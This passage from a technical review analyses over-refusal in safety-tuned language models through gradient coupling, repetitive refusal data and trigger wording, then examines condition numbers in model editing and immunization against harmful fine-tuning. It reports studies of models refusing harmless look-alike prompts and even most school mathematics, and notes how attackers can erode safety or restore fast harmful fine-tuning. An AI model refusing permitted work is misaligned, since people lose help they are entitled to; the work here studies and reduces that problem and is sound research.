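$$\Delta m = \eta\,\big(h(x)\cdot h(x_h)\big)\,\big(1 - \pi_{\text{Sorry}}(x_h) + \pi_{\text{Sure}}(x_h)\big).$$

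The last bracket can't be negative, so the margin rises whenever the hidden states have a positive inner product. The 500-step calculation probably overestimates the effect, because each step raises the margin on harmless prompts by less as the model learns to refuse harmful ones, even if the kernel never changes. If the model answers the harmful prompt with "Sure" 90% of the time and "Sorry" 10%, the last bracket is 1.8. Once it says "Sorry" 99% of the time and "Sure" 1%, the bracket is 0.02.

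The kernel was originally a theoretical tool for infinitely wide networks, where it stays constant during training. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022), Malladi, Wettig and colleagues tested it on 14 language tasks and found that fine-tuning often behaved as if the kernel were constant when they phrased the task as predicting a masked word. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that the kernel changes during fine-tuning of large language models but that its directional structure stays very stable. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), Ren and Sutherland found that the relative influence of one example on another stays roughly stable. If so, couplings measured before training should at least indicate which prompts refusal training will affect most.

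### Kernel similarity during refusal training

Lu and colleagues applied this theory to over-refusal. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B on 20,000 ordinary Alpaca examples and 1,000 toxic prompts paired with refusals, the recipe that raised refusal of harmless look-alike prompts above 20%. At a batch size of 128, three passes through the data take about 490 steps, close to the 500 in the example above. However, only about one training example in 21 is a refusal, which weakens the training signal toward refusal in each step.

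Throughout training, Lu and colleagues tracked the kernel between 25 toxic prompts, 25 look-alikes and 25 ordinary prompts. The full kernel is too large to compute, so for each pair of prompts they estimated a small block covering the model's top-ranked first tokens. They measured similarity as the block's Frobenius norm divided by the corresponding value for a prompt paired with itself. Similarity between toxic prompts and look-alikes was high from the start and stayed fairly stable. Lu and colleagues conclude that refusal training "inevitably" raises the probability of refusing look-alikes.

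That conclusion is too strong. A norm has no sign, so a large kernel shows that training on one prompt strongly affects the other, but not that the effect favours refusal. The measurement also covers only the first token, and the study doesn't test whether the look-alikes with the highest similarity are the ones the model later refuses.

Their attempt to lower the similarity provides better evidence. Before refusal training, they added a short contrastive stage using 250 look-alikes from XSTest and 500 toxic prompts. It pulled the hidden states of prompts in the same class together at a middle layer and pushed the two classes apart, while the later layers stayed frozen. This took less than a minute of GPU time and substantially reduced the kernel similarity between toxic prompts and look-alikes. They then ran refusal training as before.

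On OR-Bench, which the contrastive stage did not use, compliance with harmless prompts rose from 34% to 71% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 59% to 85% for Llama-3-8B. The share of safe responses to toxic prompts fell by only one or two percentage points, so weaker safety training is unlikely to explain the gain. For the smallest model, compliance rose from 72% to 83%, although the paper's ablation tables list 93% for what appears to be the same configuration. Simply adding the 250 look-alikes and helpful answers to them to the refusal training data raised compliance to 53% for Qwen2.5-7B and left it unchanged for Llama-3-8B.

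An intervention that reduces the coupling therefore also reduces over-refusal, as the theory predicts. But the contrastive stage alters the model's representations generally. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge science questions, for example, fell from 56% to 51%. Some other effect of the stage could therefore have reduced over-refusal. The kernel measurements after the contrastive stage also used XSTest look-alikes that had all been in that stage's training data, so they don't show how much the similarity fell for new prompts.

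Lu and colleagues also try to prove that pushing hidden states apart must lower the kernel similarity, but the proof is invalid. It bounds the kernel from above by an average of two squared norms, then replaces that average with the weighted inner product of the hidden states. The inner product is never larger than the average and often smaller, so it may not be an upper bound on the kernel. Their argument therefore depends on their measurements.

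### Testing the margin formula

Chen and colleagues tested the margin formula more directly, on Gemma-7B-it and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models. They computed a gradient for each of 200 harmful prompts paired with a refusal, then used singular value decomposition to find the ten directions that capture the most gradient energy (squared length). These directions span what they call the refusal subspace, which contained 82% to 89% of the energy of the average gradient on a different set of 200 harmful prompts.

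They then split the predicted margin change for each look-alike into a part $A$ from inside the subspace and a part $R$ from outside it. If $A$ exceeds $|R|$, the margin must rise for a small enough step. Across models and training epochs, this condition held for 70.3% to 83.7% of 200 held-out look-alikes. The margin also rises when $R$ is positive and larger than $A$, so the formula predicts a rise for at least that many prompts.

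Chen and colleagues report a median ratio of $A$ to the size of $R$ of only 1.16 to 1.25, so for a typical prompt the part outside the subspace was at least 80% as large as the part inside. This seems to contradict their argument that $R$ should be relatively small because most of the harmful gradient lies inside the subspace. The ten directions contain most of the gradient's energy, but they leave out much of what determines its effect on a given harmless prompt.

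Chen and colleagues also took a step along the average harmful gradient and compared the change in each prompt's margin with the prediction. The rank correlations were 0.35 and 0.37 for two of the models and 0.24 for the smaller Llama. These are weak results, since a first-order formula should be most accurate over a single small step. Su and Zhang, who measured margins for factual answers, found correlations above 0.97 between a linear model and the effect of small weight perturbations. Chen and colleagues don't explain why theirs are so much lower. One possibility is rounding error, because a plain gradient step at a learning rate chosen for AdamW may barely move the margins. The formula seems to predict the usual direction of the change, but it is a poor guide to which prompts will be worst affected.

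The diagnostic step used only harmful prompts, but Chen and colleagues' full training set had 200 harmful prompts, 200 ordinary ones and 100 look-alikes with helpful answers. After ordinary fine-tuning on this mixture, the average refusal margin on held-out look-alikes fell in all three models, for example from 0.215 to −0.093 in the smaller Llama. (These values are presumably averages per token, since the total log-probabilities of two whole replies would normally differ by far more.) The harmful prompts may still have pushed the margin up, but the helpful examples pushed it down by more. Forecasting over-refusal therefore requires the couplings with the whole training mixture.

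### Removing the shared directions

Chen and colleagues' remedy, GOAL, changes the gradients of the look-alikes and leaves the harmful gradients alone. It removes the part of each look-alike's helpful gradient that lies in the refusal subspace, and it adds a contrastive loss similar to that of Lu and colleagues. They reason that, inside this subspace, a step towards the helpful reply can raise the probability of the refusal more than that of the helpful reply. Their condition for this held for 69.5% to 76.1% of held-out look-alikes.

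Several control experiments on Llama-2-7B-Chat tested the projection without the contrastive loss. The table below gives compliance on the hard subset of OR-Bench and the share of safe responses on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful prompts.

| Change to ordinary fine-tuning | Compliance with harmless prompts | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 96% |
| Halve the weight of harmful examples | 68.6% | 86% |
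| Remove conflicts between gradients (PCGrad) | 67.0% | 96% |
| Project out the average harmful gradient | 69.9% | 95% |
| Project out the refusal subspace | 72.0% | 95% |
| Project out a subspace from ordinary prompts | 51.2% | not reported |
| Project out a random subspace | 59.7% | not reported |

As the margin formula suggests, halving the weight of the harmful examples weakens both the push towards refusal on harmless prompts and the refusals that developers want. PCGrad, a general method for training on several objectives, intervenes only when two objectives' gradients have a negative inner product. It barely helped, which makes sense if the harmful gradient is positively coupled to both replies, but more strongly to the refusal.

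Projecting out the random subspace lowered compliance by about six points, which is harder to explain. The subspace has ten dimensions, while the model had more than a million trainable weights, so removing it should barely change a gradient. Yet compliance also fell on the other four over-refusal benchmarks, and the standard deviation on this benchmark across five repetitions of ordinary fine-tuning was only 0.7 points. Something other than the projection must have differed between the runs, or the implementation had an unintended effect. Either possibility makes the six-point gain from the refusal subspace less convincing.

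The projection's effect on the margin was also modest. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data lowered the average margin by 0.24 to 0.31, and the projection lowered it by a further 0.025 to 0.055. On the newer Qwen3-8B, ordinary fine-tuning raised compliance with the hard OR-Bench prompts from 84.4% to 86.0%, and the full GOAL method raised it to 86.1%. Most of the benefit in these experiments seems to come from including look-alikes with helpful answers, and the geometry seems to add a smaller improvement on some models.

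Chen and colleagues trained with AdamW, which rescales the gradient, so the couplings in the margin formula should include that rescaling. They checked that it didn't undo the projection. After rescaling, the part of the look-alike gradients inside the refusal subspace was only about 4% of their total length.

### Repetitive refusals

Other researchers explain over-refusal by the training data, without reference to gradients. One suspected cause is repetition, since safety datasets pair thousands of different harmful prompts with nearly the same apology.

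Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, measured how repetitive the replies are in three safety datasets. In WildJailbreak, the most repetitive of the three, distinct two-word sequences made up 4.8% of all two-word sequences. The other two scored 10.3% and 15.2%, compared with 20.5% for general instruction data.

They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on mixtures of 100,000 examples with different shares of safety data. Their false-refusal measure on XSTest rose from 63% with no safety data to 84% when safety data made up 40% of the mixture and 97% when it made up all of it. The 63% is hard to interpret because they define the measure as the "precision of rejecting benign prompts", which is not an ordinary refusal rate. The measure also fell slightly between shares of 50% and 70% before rising again. The experiment varied the amount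 of safety data rather than its repetitiveness, so it can't show that repetition caused the increase.

In the same study, Liu and colleagues used a tool called FlowLens to find the main directions in which the model's internal states vary. They report that safety data concentrates the variation in a few directions, and they attribute false refusals to this concentration. Their remedy is an extra loss term that they say penalises concentration, but the formula they give is minus the share of variance in the leading directions, so minimising it increases concentration. Training with this term raised the model's XSTest score from 0.51 to 0.86. The remedy may well work, but if the printed formula is correct, its success is evidence against their diagnosis.

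Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, connect repetition to gradients more directly. They paired the same four harmful prompts with different kinds of reply and computed the gradient of the output layer of Llama-3-8B. The gradient's norm was 58.6 for a fixed refusal, 54.4 for an arbitrary fixed sentence, and only 7.3 for natural safe replies written for each prompt. The gradients for the natural replies and the fixed refusal were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.05.

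Zhang and colleagues' result comes from only four prompts and one layer, and they were studying whether safety survives later training, not over-refusal. Still, it suggests how repetition could matter. The length of the average harmful gradient multiplies both couplings in the margin formula, so a stock refusal to which the model assigns low probability can have a large effect at the start of training. Identical replies also make the individual gradients more alike, so they add up instead of partly cancelling. This might help explain why, in *Refuse without Refusal*, training on reasons for refusing left the model far more willing to answer XSTest's safe prompts than training on bare statements of refusal.

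### Harmless wording as a trigger

Harmful prompts contain a lot of harmless language, and a model trained to refuse them may learn to refuse that language too. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this by having GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each harmful training prompt while keeping the rest. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became a request for steps to open it and retrieve documents "legally and securely". They call these sanitised prompts refusal triggers.

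Llama-3-8B-Lexi-Uncensored, a version of Llama 3 with its refusals largely removed, refused 3.6% of the triggers before safety training. After training on a mixture of harmful prompts with refusals and ordinary prompts with helpful replies, it refused 71.4%. Xue and colleagues also had GPT-4o rephrase the triggers at three increasing distances from the original, and refusals fell to 70.6%, 64.3% and 45.4%. Paraphrasing alone barely changed the refusal rate, so the model had not just memorised exact phrases. The rate fell much further when the rephrasing dropped several of the original events or objects.

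If the trigger wording causes the refusals, training on helpful answers to prompts with that wording should reduce them efficiently. Xue and colleagues compared 248 of these matched examples with about 22,000 ordinary Alpaca examples, each combined with the same harmful data. With the Alpaca examples, the model refused 99.9% of OR-Bench's hard prompts and 95.8% of school mathematics problems. With the matched examples, it refused 59.2% and 1.0%. The model trained on matched examples was also less safe, since attacks on the SorryBench benchmark succeeded 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.4% for the Alpaca run. That difference seems too small to explain the whole drop in refusals, especially on mathematics.

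The comparison may exaggerate how badly ordinary data performs, because refusing nearly all school mathematics is far more extreme than what Lu and colleagues found with a similar amount of Alpaca data. Xue and colleagues also write that their method brings refusals below the level before safety training, but none of their results for this kind of training show that. Before safety training, the model refused only 16.8% of OR-Bench's hard prompts.

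### Whether the data explanations compete with gradient coupling

Repetitive refusals and shared wording mostly explain the coupling. In the kernel formula, the fixed refusal appears in the error term, because every harmful example pushes the model towards the same tokens. The shared wording appears in the kernel, because prompts with similar wording tend to have similar hidden states. Xue and colleagues found that the harmless prompts a model refused were closer to the triggers in hidden-state space than those it answered. The inner product of the final hidden states determines the kernel for the output layer, although their measure averages cosines over many layers.

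The same formula explains why 248 matched examples can do more than 22,000 ordinary ones. A helpful example lowers the refusal margin on a look-alike only to the extent that their gradients are coupled, and an Alpaca request for a recipe has little in common with a question about filing cabinets. When Xue and colleagues replaced the matched examples with more distant paraphrases, refusals of ordinary queries rose from 21.1% to 54.6% and then 60.3%.

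An experiment by Chen and colleagues helps separate the effects of shared refusals and harmful prompts on gradient concentration. They paired harmful prompts with refusals, ordinary prompts with the same refusals, and the ordinary prompts with helpful replies. Each group's ten leading directions contained 29% of the gradient energy for ordinary prompts with helpful replies, 57% for ordinary prompts with refusals, and 78% for harmful prompts with refusals. Shared refusals thus account for much of the concentration, and harmful prompts add to it.

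When Chen and colleagues subtracted each group's average gradient, the shares dropped to 24%, 32% and 59%. They take this as evidence that the structure goes beyond a common refusal text. That is correct for the gradients, but the average drives over-refusal, since $\bar g$ is the only property of the harmful examples in the one-step formula. Subtracting the average also removed most of the extra concentration from stock refusals, so repeating the same refusal text may matter more for over-refusal than the remaining percentages suggest.

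These couplings don't explain all over-refusal. Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with only 26.5% of OR-Bench's hard prompts before Chen and colleagues trained it. Couplings computed at that starting point can describe the effect of the next round of training, but not why the model already refused so many of them. A forecast of over-refusal therefore also has to include each prompt's starting margin.

Gradient coupling is more useful than the weight change for forecasting damage, because a developer can compute it with only the starting model, the training data and some look-alikes with sample replies. But a developer can also make a forecast from the text alone. The paraphrasing experiment ordered prompts by how much of the harmful training prompts' content they kept, and that ordering matched the refusal rates after training. None of these studies tested whether couplings computed before training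 are better than similarity of wording at predicting which prompts a model will refuse.

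## What condition numbers bound and what they do not

Gradient couplings compare pairs of examples. A condition number describes a single matrix, and several papers use one to explain or control the side effects of training. It is the ratio

$$\kappa(A) = \frac{\sigma_{\max}(A)}{\sigma_{\min}(A)},$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ and $\sigma_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest singular values of the matrix $A$, the factors by which it stretches vectors along its principal directions. A matrix that stretches every direction equally has a condition number of 1.

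The condition number of a loss's Hessian governs how fast gradient descent converges. For a weight matrix, it governs how much the input must change to keep the same output when the matrix changes slightly. Neither quantity measures off-target damage, although papers on both kinds of matrix have treated the condition number as a cause of damage or a defence against it.

### Convergence speed and the Hessian

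Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, give the standard convergence result for a strongly convex loss, one that curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction. With a suitable constant step size, gradient descent satisfies

$$\|w_t - w^*\|^2 \le \Big(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\Big)^t \|w_0 - w^*\|^2,$$

where $w_t$ is the weights after $t$ steps, $w^*$ is the minimum and $\kappa$ is the condition number of the Hessian. The sharpest direction limits the step size, because a step that is too long overshoots there. The flattest direction then has to make do with the same step size. If the step size is $1/\sigma_{\max}$ and $\kappa$ is 100, the error along the flattest direction shrinks by 1% per step and takes about 230 steps to fall to a tenth.

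Damage depends on the size of the eigenvalues, but the condition number gives only their ratio. The table compares three Hessians for a weight change of length 0.1, using the largest eigenvalue to bound the worst-case damage.

| Hessian | Condition number | Steps to cut the error tenfold | Worst-case damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| diag(1, 0.01) | 100 | about 230 | 0.005 |
| diag(100, 1) | 100 | about 230 | 0.5 |
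| diag(1, 0.000001) | 1,000,000 | about 2.3 million | 0.005 |

The first two have the same condition number, but their worst-case damage differs by a factor of 100. The last has the same worst-case damage as the first, but its condition number is 10,000 times as large. Its average damage over random directions is slightly lower than the first's because its flat direction is flatter.

If the quadratic approximation holds, the most damaging weight change of a given length does $\kappa$ times as much damage as the least damaging one, where $\kappa$ is the condition number. A large $\kappa$ is therefore a good reason to measure the direction of the weight change, but we can't tell from it which direction training will take. The condition number also limits how much a preconditioner can help.

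The convergence formula uses the Hessian of the loss being minimised, while damage depends on the Hessian of the behaviour to preserve, and the two are connected only indirectly. With $\kappa = 100$ and the step size above, ten steps complete the movement along the sharpest direction of the training loss and cover about 10% of the distance along the flattest. Poor conditioning thus affects where the weights are when training stops, but whether that location is harmful depends on the Hessian of the behaviour to preserve.

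The condition number is also hard to determine for language models. Most eigenvalues of a Fisher matrix estimated from a small sample are zero, and including them makes the condition number infinite. Researchers usually divide the largest eigenvalue by the smallest nonzero one instead, so the result depends on the sample and on what they treat as zero.

### The case for the condition number in model editing

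*Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the strongest argument that a condition number drives off-target damage. Model editing changes individual facts stored in a model, such as who holds an office, by directly altering a few weight matrices. Like unlearning, it should change only the chosen content. A single edit usually does little harm, but after a few hundred edits in sequence a model can lose its general abilities.

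Ma and colleagues treat one matrix $W$ in a model's feed-forward layers as a memory. An input vector $k$, called a key, represents the subject of a fact, and the output $v = Wk$ represents what the model recalls about it. An edit adds a matrix $\Delta W$. They then ask how far an unrelated key would have to move for the edited matrix to return its old value, so that $(W + \Delta W)(k + \Delta k) = v$. The leading part of their bound, slightly simplified, is

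$$\frac{\|\Delta k\|}{\|k\|} \;\lesssim\; \frac{\kappa(W)}{\gamma}\,\frac{\|\Delta W\|}{\|W\|}, \qquad \gamma = 1 - \kappa(W)\frac{\|\Delta W\|}{\|W\|} > 0,$$

where the norm of a matrix is its largest singular value. They read this as a bound on how badly an edit disturbs other facts, which gets worse as the condition number rises.

They then edited Llama-2-7B with ROME, MEMIT and MEND, and the condition number of the edited matrix rose rapidly with all three methods. The model's general abilities declined slowly at first, then fast at about the time the condition number shot up. They concluded that each edit leaves the matrix more fragile for the next.

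The rise came from the top of the spectrum. With MEMIT, the largest singular value of the summed edits was 7.46 after 10 edits, 23.39 after 100 and 935 after 200, while the smallest singular value of the edited matrix barely moved. Their remedy, PRUNE, therefore shrinks the large singular values of the summed edits and leaves the original matrix alone. If $s$ is the largest singular value of the original matrix, PRUNE replaces any larger singular value $\hat\sigma$ of the summed edits with

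$$s + \log_\alpha(\hat\sigma / s),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the restraint. If $s$ were 10 and $\alpha$ were $e$, the value of 935 would become about 14.5.

This worked well. In one experiment, Llama-2-7B went through 200 ROME edits that changed the definitions of concepts.

| After 200 edits | ROME | ROME with PRUNE |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, with a hint in the prompt | 0% | 72.9% |
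| Answering questions from a passage | 0% | 22.2% |
| Two-way inference | 0% | 46.2% |
| Edits the model still recalls | 10.1% | 35.8% |

The inference score is close to chance, so the gain there may only mean that the model still gives one of the two permitted answers. But the restraint reduced the damage while preserving more of the edits, so weaker editing can't explain the result.

### What the theorem bounds

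The trouble is that $\Delta k$ is not the damage. Nothing in the model adjusts a key to compensate for an edit. Earlier layers supply the same key as before, at least if the edit touches only one layer, and the edited matrix returns $(W + \Delta W)k$. The error in the layer's output is then

$$(W+\Delta W)k - Wk = \Delta W\,k, \qquad \|\Delta W\,k\| \le \|\Delta W\|\,\|k\|,$$

with no condition number in it.

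Edits that change the output by the same amount can require very different adjustments to the key to restore the old output. Let $W$ be diag(1, 0.01), with condition number 100, and let the key be (1, 1). Suppose an edit adds 0.005 to the second diagonal entry. The output changes by 0.005, and restoring it requires lowering the second entry of the key from 1 to 0.667. If $W$ is instead the identity matrix, with condition number 1, the same edit also changes the output by 0.005, but restoring it only requires lowering the second entry of the key to 0.995. The required adjustment is 67 times as large in the badly conditioned case.

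The theorem doesn't support the claim about accumulating fragility either. By definition $\kappa(W)/\|W\| = 1/\sigma_{\min}(W)$, so the largest singular value cancels and the leading term is $\|\Delta W\|/(\gamma\,\sigma_{\min})$. The same cancellation happens in the remaining terms of the full theorem. Since the smallest singular value barely changed, the bound for the 201st edit is about the same as for the first if the two edits are the same size, despite the dramatic rise in the condition number. Larger edits would raise the bound, but their size would then explain the increase.

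A condition number does appear if we measure the output error relative to the output. For keys in the row space of $W$, this relative error is at most $\kappa(W)\|\Delta W\|/\|W\|$. But the largest singular value cancels here too, which leaves $\|\Delta W\|/\sigma_{\min}$.

The theorem also requires $\gamma$ to be positive, which means that the edit must be smaller than the smallest singular value of $W$. Ma and colleagues checked that single edits were much smaller than $W$ as a whole, which is a weaker test. If $W$ has a condition number of 100, an edit of 2% of its norm would pass their check but violate the theorem's requirement. $W$ also has more inputs than outputs, so many keys give the same value. The theorem covers only the shortest of these keys, which may not be the one the model uses.

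PRUNE can still work, though the theorem doesn't explain why. Shrinking the largest singular values of the summed edits reduces $\|\Delta W\|$, which does appear in the output error. It also lowers the condition number, so the experiments can't separate the two effects. One way to separate them would be to raise the smallest singular values of the edited matrix while keeping $\|\Delta W\|$ fixed. Ma and colleagues report no such experiment.

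The condition number of a weight matrix can stay constant while the layer's output becomes useless. For example, replacing $W$ with $-W$ leaves every singular value the same but reverses the sign of every output. The condition number can also change enormously with no damage. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called SpecDef that multiplies selected singular values of a weight matrix and inserts an extra linear layer to cancel the effect. If the original matrix is the identity and SpecDef multiplies one singular value by 1,000, the condition number goes from 1 to 1,000 while the network's outputs stay the same.

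The condition number could still work as a rough marker of which matrices matter. *The Condition Number as a Scale-Invariant Proxy for Information Encoding* (2025) argues for this use and proposes KappaTune, a method that computes each weight matrix's condition number before training, then trains only a fixed number of matrices with the lowest values and freezes the rest. It argues that a matrix with a low condition number is less specialised, so changing it should disturb less existing knowledge. Multiplying a whole matrix by a constant doesn't change its condition number, so the method avoids the simplest version of the rescaling objection. But freezing most of a model limits forgetting whichever matrices are frozen, so KappaTune supports the condition number as a marker only if it causes less forgetting than training a random choice of the same number of weights, at equal success on the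 new task.

Two related measures predicted forgetting poorly in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026). Researchers fine-tuned models on Python code or mathematical web pages, then compared their loss on general text with properties of the unembedding matrix, the output weights of the last layer. Effective rank, which estimates how many directions a matrix uses, hardly varied between models, so it was little help in predicting forgetting. Isotropy, which measures how evenly a matrix treats different directions, had a weak linear relationship with the loss. Models trained with a particular weight decay were a clear exception, performing well despite very low isotropy.

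### Direction and size in later editing studies

Two studies from 2026 examined why sequential editing ruins models, and both suggest causes other than the condition number. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined which parts of the spectrum of Llama-3-8B's feed-forward matrices support the model's abilities. They rebuilt the matrices from only the leading singular directions that account for 5% of the sum of the singular values, and the model kept about 62.6% of its original performance on a set of language-understanding tasks.

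They then divided the spectrum into ten groups, each with a tenth of that sum, and added random perturbations of equal norm to one group at a time. Perturbing the top two groups sharply reduced performance, while perturbing the bottom three had little effect. The size of a weight change is therefore not enough to predict damage. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because the top groups contain fewer directions and the same total perturbation changes each of them more.

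Zhang and colleagues also tracked the leading directions through 2,000 MEMIT edits, made in 20 rounds of 100. By the last round, individual leading directions had become almost perpendicular to the originals, and the model had collapsed. They attribute the collapse mainly to the corruption of these directions. The timing fits this explanation only loosely, because performance began to fall rapidly after round 10, but their measure of similarity between the old and new leading subspaces dropped sharply only after about round 15.

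Their remedy, REVIVE, removes from each edit every component that reads from or writes to a leading direction. On average, Llama-3 models edited this way kept 86% of their language-understanding performance after 10,000 edits, while the performance of those edited with plain MEMIT fell to almost zero after 3,000. PRUNE also failed over this longer run. After 10,000 edits from a question-answering dataset, the model reproduced none of the edits and correctly answered 0.08% of unrelated questions, down from 31.83% before editing.

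This is good evidence for protecting the leading directions, but REVIVE also limits how much the weights grow. In one layer of another model, GPT-J, 10,000 plain MEMIT edits increased the weight matrix's norm from about 106 to 20,947, while edits filtered by REVIVE increased it only to 163. Some of the benefit could come from limiting this growth rather than from protecting the leading directions.

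*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) criticises the PRUNE analysis for treating each edit in isolation, without describing how the matrix evolves. The paper instead bounds the norm of the weights after $t$ edits. The bound grows in proportion to $t$ if each edit ignores the previous ones, and with $\log t$ if each edit protects the keys of previous edits. It doesn't grow if the method always reproduces the solution that fits all the edits jointly.

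The joint solution minimises the error on the new facts plus a penalty on $\|\Delta W K_0\|^2$, where the columns of $K_0$ are keys for knowledge the model should keep. This penalty is the output error $\Delta W k$ from above, squared and summed over the preserved keys. It measures the weight change by its effect on those keys and doesn't require a condition number.

In experiments that applied 10,000 edits one at a time, the three kinds of method performed in the order the bounds suggest. With the joint solution, Qwen3-8B recalled 91.3% of its edits after all 10,000, and its MMLU score fell from 72.5 after the first 1,000 edits to 70.5 at the end. The norms of its edited layers grew only modestly. With the version of MEMIT that protects previous keys, the norm rose steeply at around 6,000 edits, just as accuracy on a sentiment test collapsed. PRUNE and three similar restraints postponed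 collapse by only a few hundred edits.

A growing norm may be partly an effect of the collapse as well as a cause. Liu and colleagues assume that keys and errors stay within fixed limits, but note that these limits can grow with the weights once a model is close to collapse. Larger weights then lead to larger edits, which enlarge the weights again. A sudden jump in the norm is a useful warning during editing, but it may come too late to count as a prediction.

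### Model immunization

Model immunization is a suitable use of the condition number of a Hessian. The aim is to release a model that is hard to fine-tune for harmful purposes but easy to fine-tune for others. Immunization defends against deliberate safety erosion, and any loss of ordinary ability it causes is off-target damage.

Zheng and colleagues analyse an attacker who keeps the model's features fixed and trains a linear classifier on top of them. They call a model immunized if its features make the condition number of the Hessian much larger for the harmful task but no larger for the original task, and the model still performs well on the original task. For a linear feature extractor $\theta$ and squared error, the Hessian is $\theta^{\top} K \theta$, where $K = X^{\top}X$ summarises how the task's input data $X$ vary.

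Suppose the original task has $K = \mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$ and the harmful task has $K = \mathrm{diag}(1, 4)$, so both have condition number 4. A feature extractor that doubles the second feature changes the Hessians to $\mathrm{diag}(4, 4)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(1, 16)$, which lowers the original task's condition number to 1 and raises the harmful task's to 16. If both tasks had the same $K$, every feature extractor would affect them equally. Zheng and colleagues show more generally that the two goals conflict when the data for both tasks vary along the same directions in the same order.

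Immunization could make it harder to correct over-refusal by fine-tuning on helpful answers to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The two kinds of prompt have similar hidden states, so slowing training on harmful prompts may also slow training on their harmless look-alikes. Existing tests of immunization use harmless tasks that are much less similar to the harmful ones.

On a house-price dataset, immunization raised the harmful task's condition number about 19-fold and cut the other task's to about a twentieth of its original value. Gradient descent slowed down on the harmful task and sped up on the other, as the formula predicts. Zheng and colleagues also tried the method on two image classifiers trained on ImageNet. In one experiment, recognizing car models stood in for a harmful task, and the method again slowed learning on it.

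In the same experiments, conditioning was a poor guide to damage to existing abilities. Immunizing the ResNet18 classifier against the car task improved the condition number for ImageNet by 30%, yet ImageNet accuracy fell from 68.2% to 62.4%. In another experiment, a cruder method made the ImageNet condition number of a vision transformer about 64 times worse, but accuracy fell only from 81.8% to 80.7%. This is unsurprising because the condition number describes how quickly a new classifier would train on the features, not how well the best one would perform.

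*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) argues that a high condition number is "necessary but not sufficient" for slow harmful fine-tuning. The convergence formula is an upper bound on the remaining error, so a small $\kappa$ guarantees fast progress, but progress can also be fast when $\kappa$ is large. With the Hessian diag(1, 0.000001), for example, $\kappa$ is a million, yet a model whose error lies entirely along the sharp direction reaches the minimum in one step with a learning rate of 1. A high condition number is also necessary only if the learning rate is sensible, because a tiny learning rate makes training slow whatever the condition number.

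Nguyen and colleagues therefore derive bounds that also depend on the size of the gradients during training. These bounds guarantee slow progress only if the condition number is large and the gradients are small, meaning that the harmful loss is nearly flat around the released model. Their method, BECON, adds one training term to increase the condition number and another to flatten the harmful loss around the model.

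They tested both terms by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, 80% school mathematics and 20% harmful. The harmful score is the percentage of responses to malicious prompts that a moderation model flags.

| Preparation before fine-tuning | Harmful score | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 23.94 | 10.90% |
| With the condition-number term | 20.13 | 15.00% |
| With the plateau term | 10.40 | 15.07% |
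| With both | 3.72 | 15.43% |

The plateau term did far more than the condition-number term on its own. Computing the real condition number of a language model's Hessian is impractical, so BECON uses a rough substitute. It splits each batch of harmful examples into small groups and compares the squared lengths of their gradients, pushing the largest up and the smallest down. Because this substitute is rough, and pushing the smallest gradients down overlaps with the plateau term, the result isn't a clean comparison of the two ideas.

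The protection weakened when an attacker trained for longer. With purely harmful data, the harmful score was 1.0 after 5 passes through the data, 27.5 after 20 and 50.2 after 50. Rosati and colleagues, who slow fine-tuning by inflating the largest curvature, prove that an attacker who knows enough about such a defence can restore fast training by making the model moderately larger.

BECON also had side effects before any further fine-tuning. Immunization lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 71.7% on the ARC-Easy science questions and from 59.0% to 55.3% on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion. The MMLU score barely changed, and the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose from 38.9% to 42.5%. The condition number that BECON enlarges is that of the harmful loss, so developers could not have used it to predict which of these scores would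 fall.

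## Overlap between the weight change and high-curvature directions

To see how much the direction of the weight change matters, we can separate it from the length in the quadratic estimate of the damage:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}F\delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\delta\|^2 \sum_i \lambda_i\, p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{(v_i^{\top}\delta)^2}{\|\delta\|^2}.$$

Here $\lambda_i$ and $v_i$ are the eigenvalues and unit eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix for the behaviour we want to preserve. The number $p_i$ is the share of the squared length of $\delta$ that lies along $v_i$, and the shares add up to 1.

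Suppose ten eigenvalues are 100 and all the others are zero. A weight change of length 0.1 with 10% of its squared length in those ten directions causes a divergence of 0.05 nats. If the share is 0.01%, the divergence is 0.00005 nats. Two runs from the same starting model could differ this much even though the curvature spectrum is the same for both.

The spectrum alone can make refusals look harder to disturb than they are, as it did in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. Safety training lowered the largest eigenvalues of the safety Fisher matrix by a factor of about 100 in most layers. Yet after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, models that had refused nearly everything gave unsafe answers to as many as 85.7% of harmful requests. When a model is nearly certain to refuse, a small shift in the log-odds of refusal produces almost no divergence, so the eigenvalues are small, but a larger shift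 can still reverse the model's preference.

### Whether training enters the sharp directions

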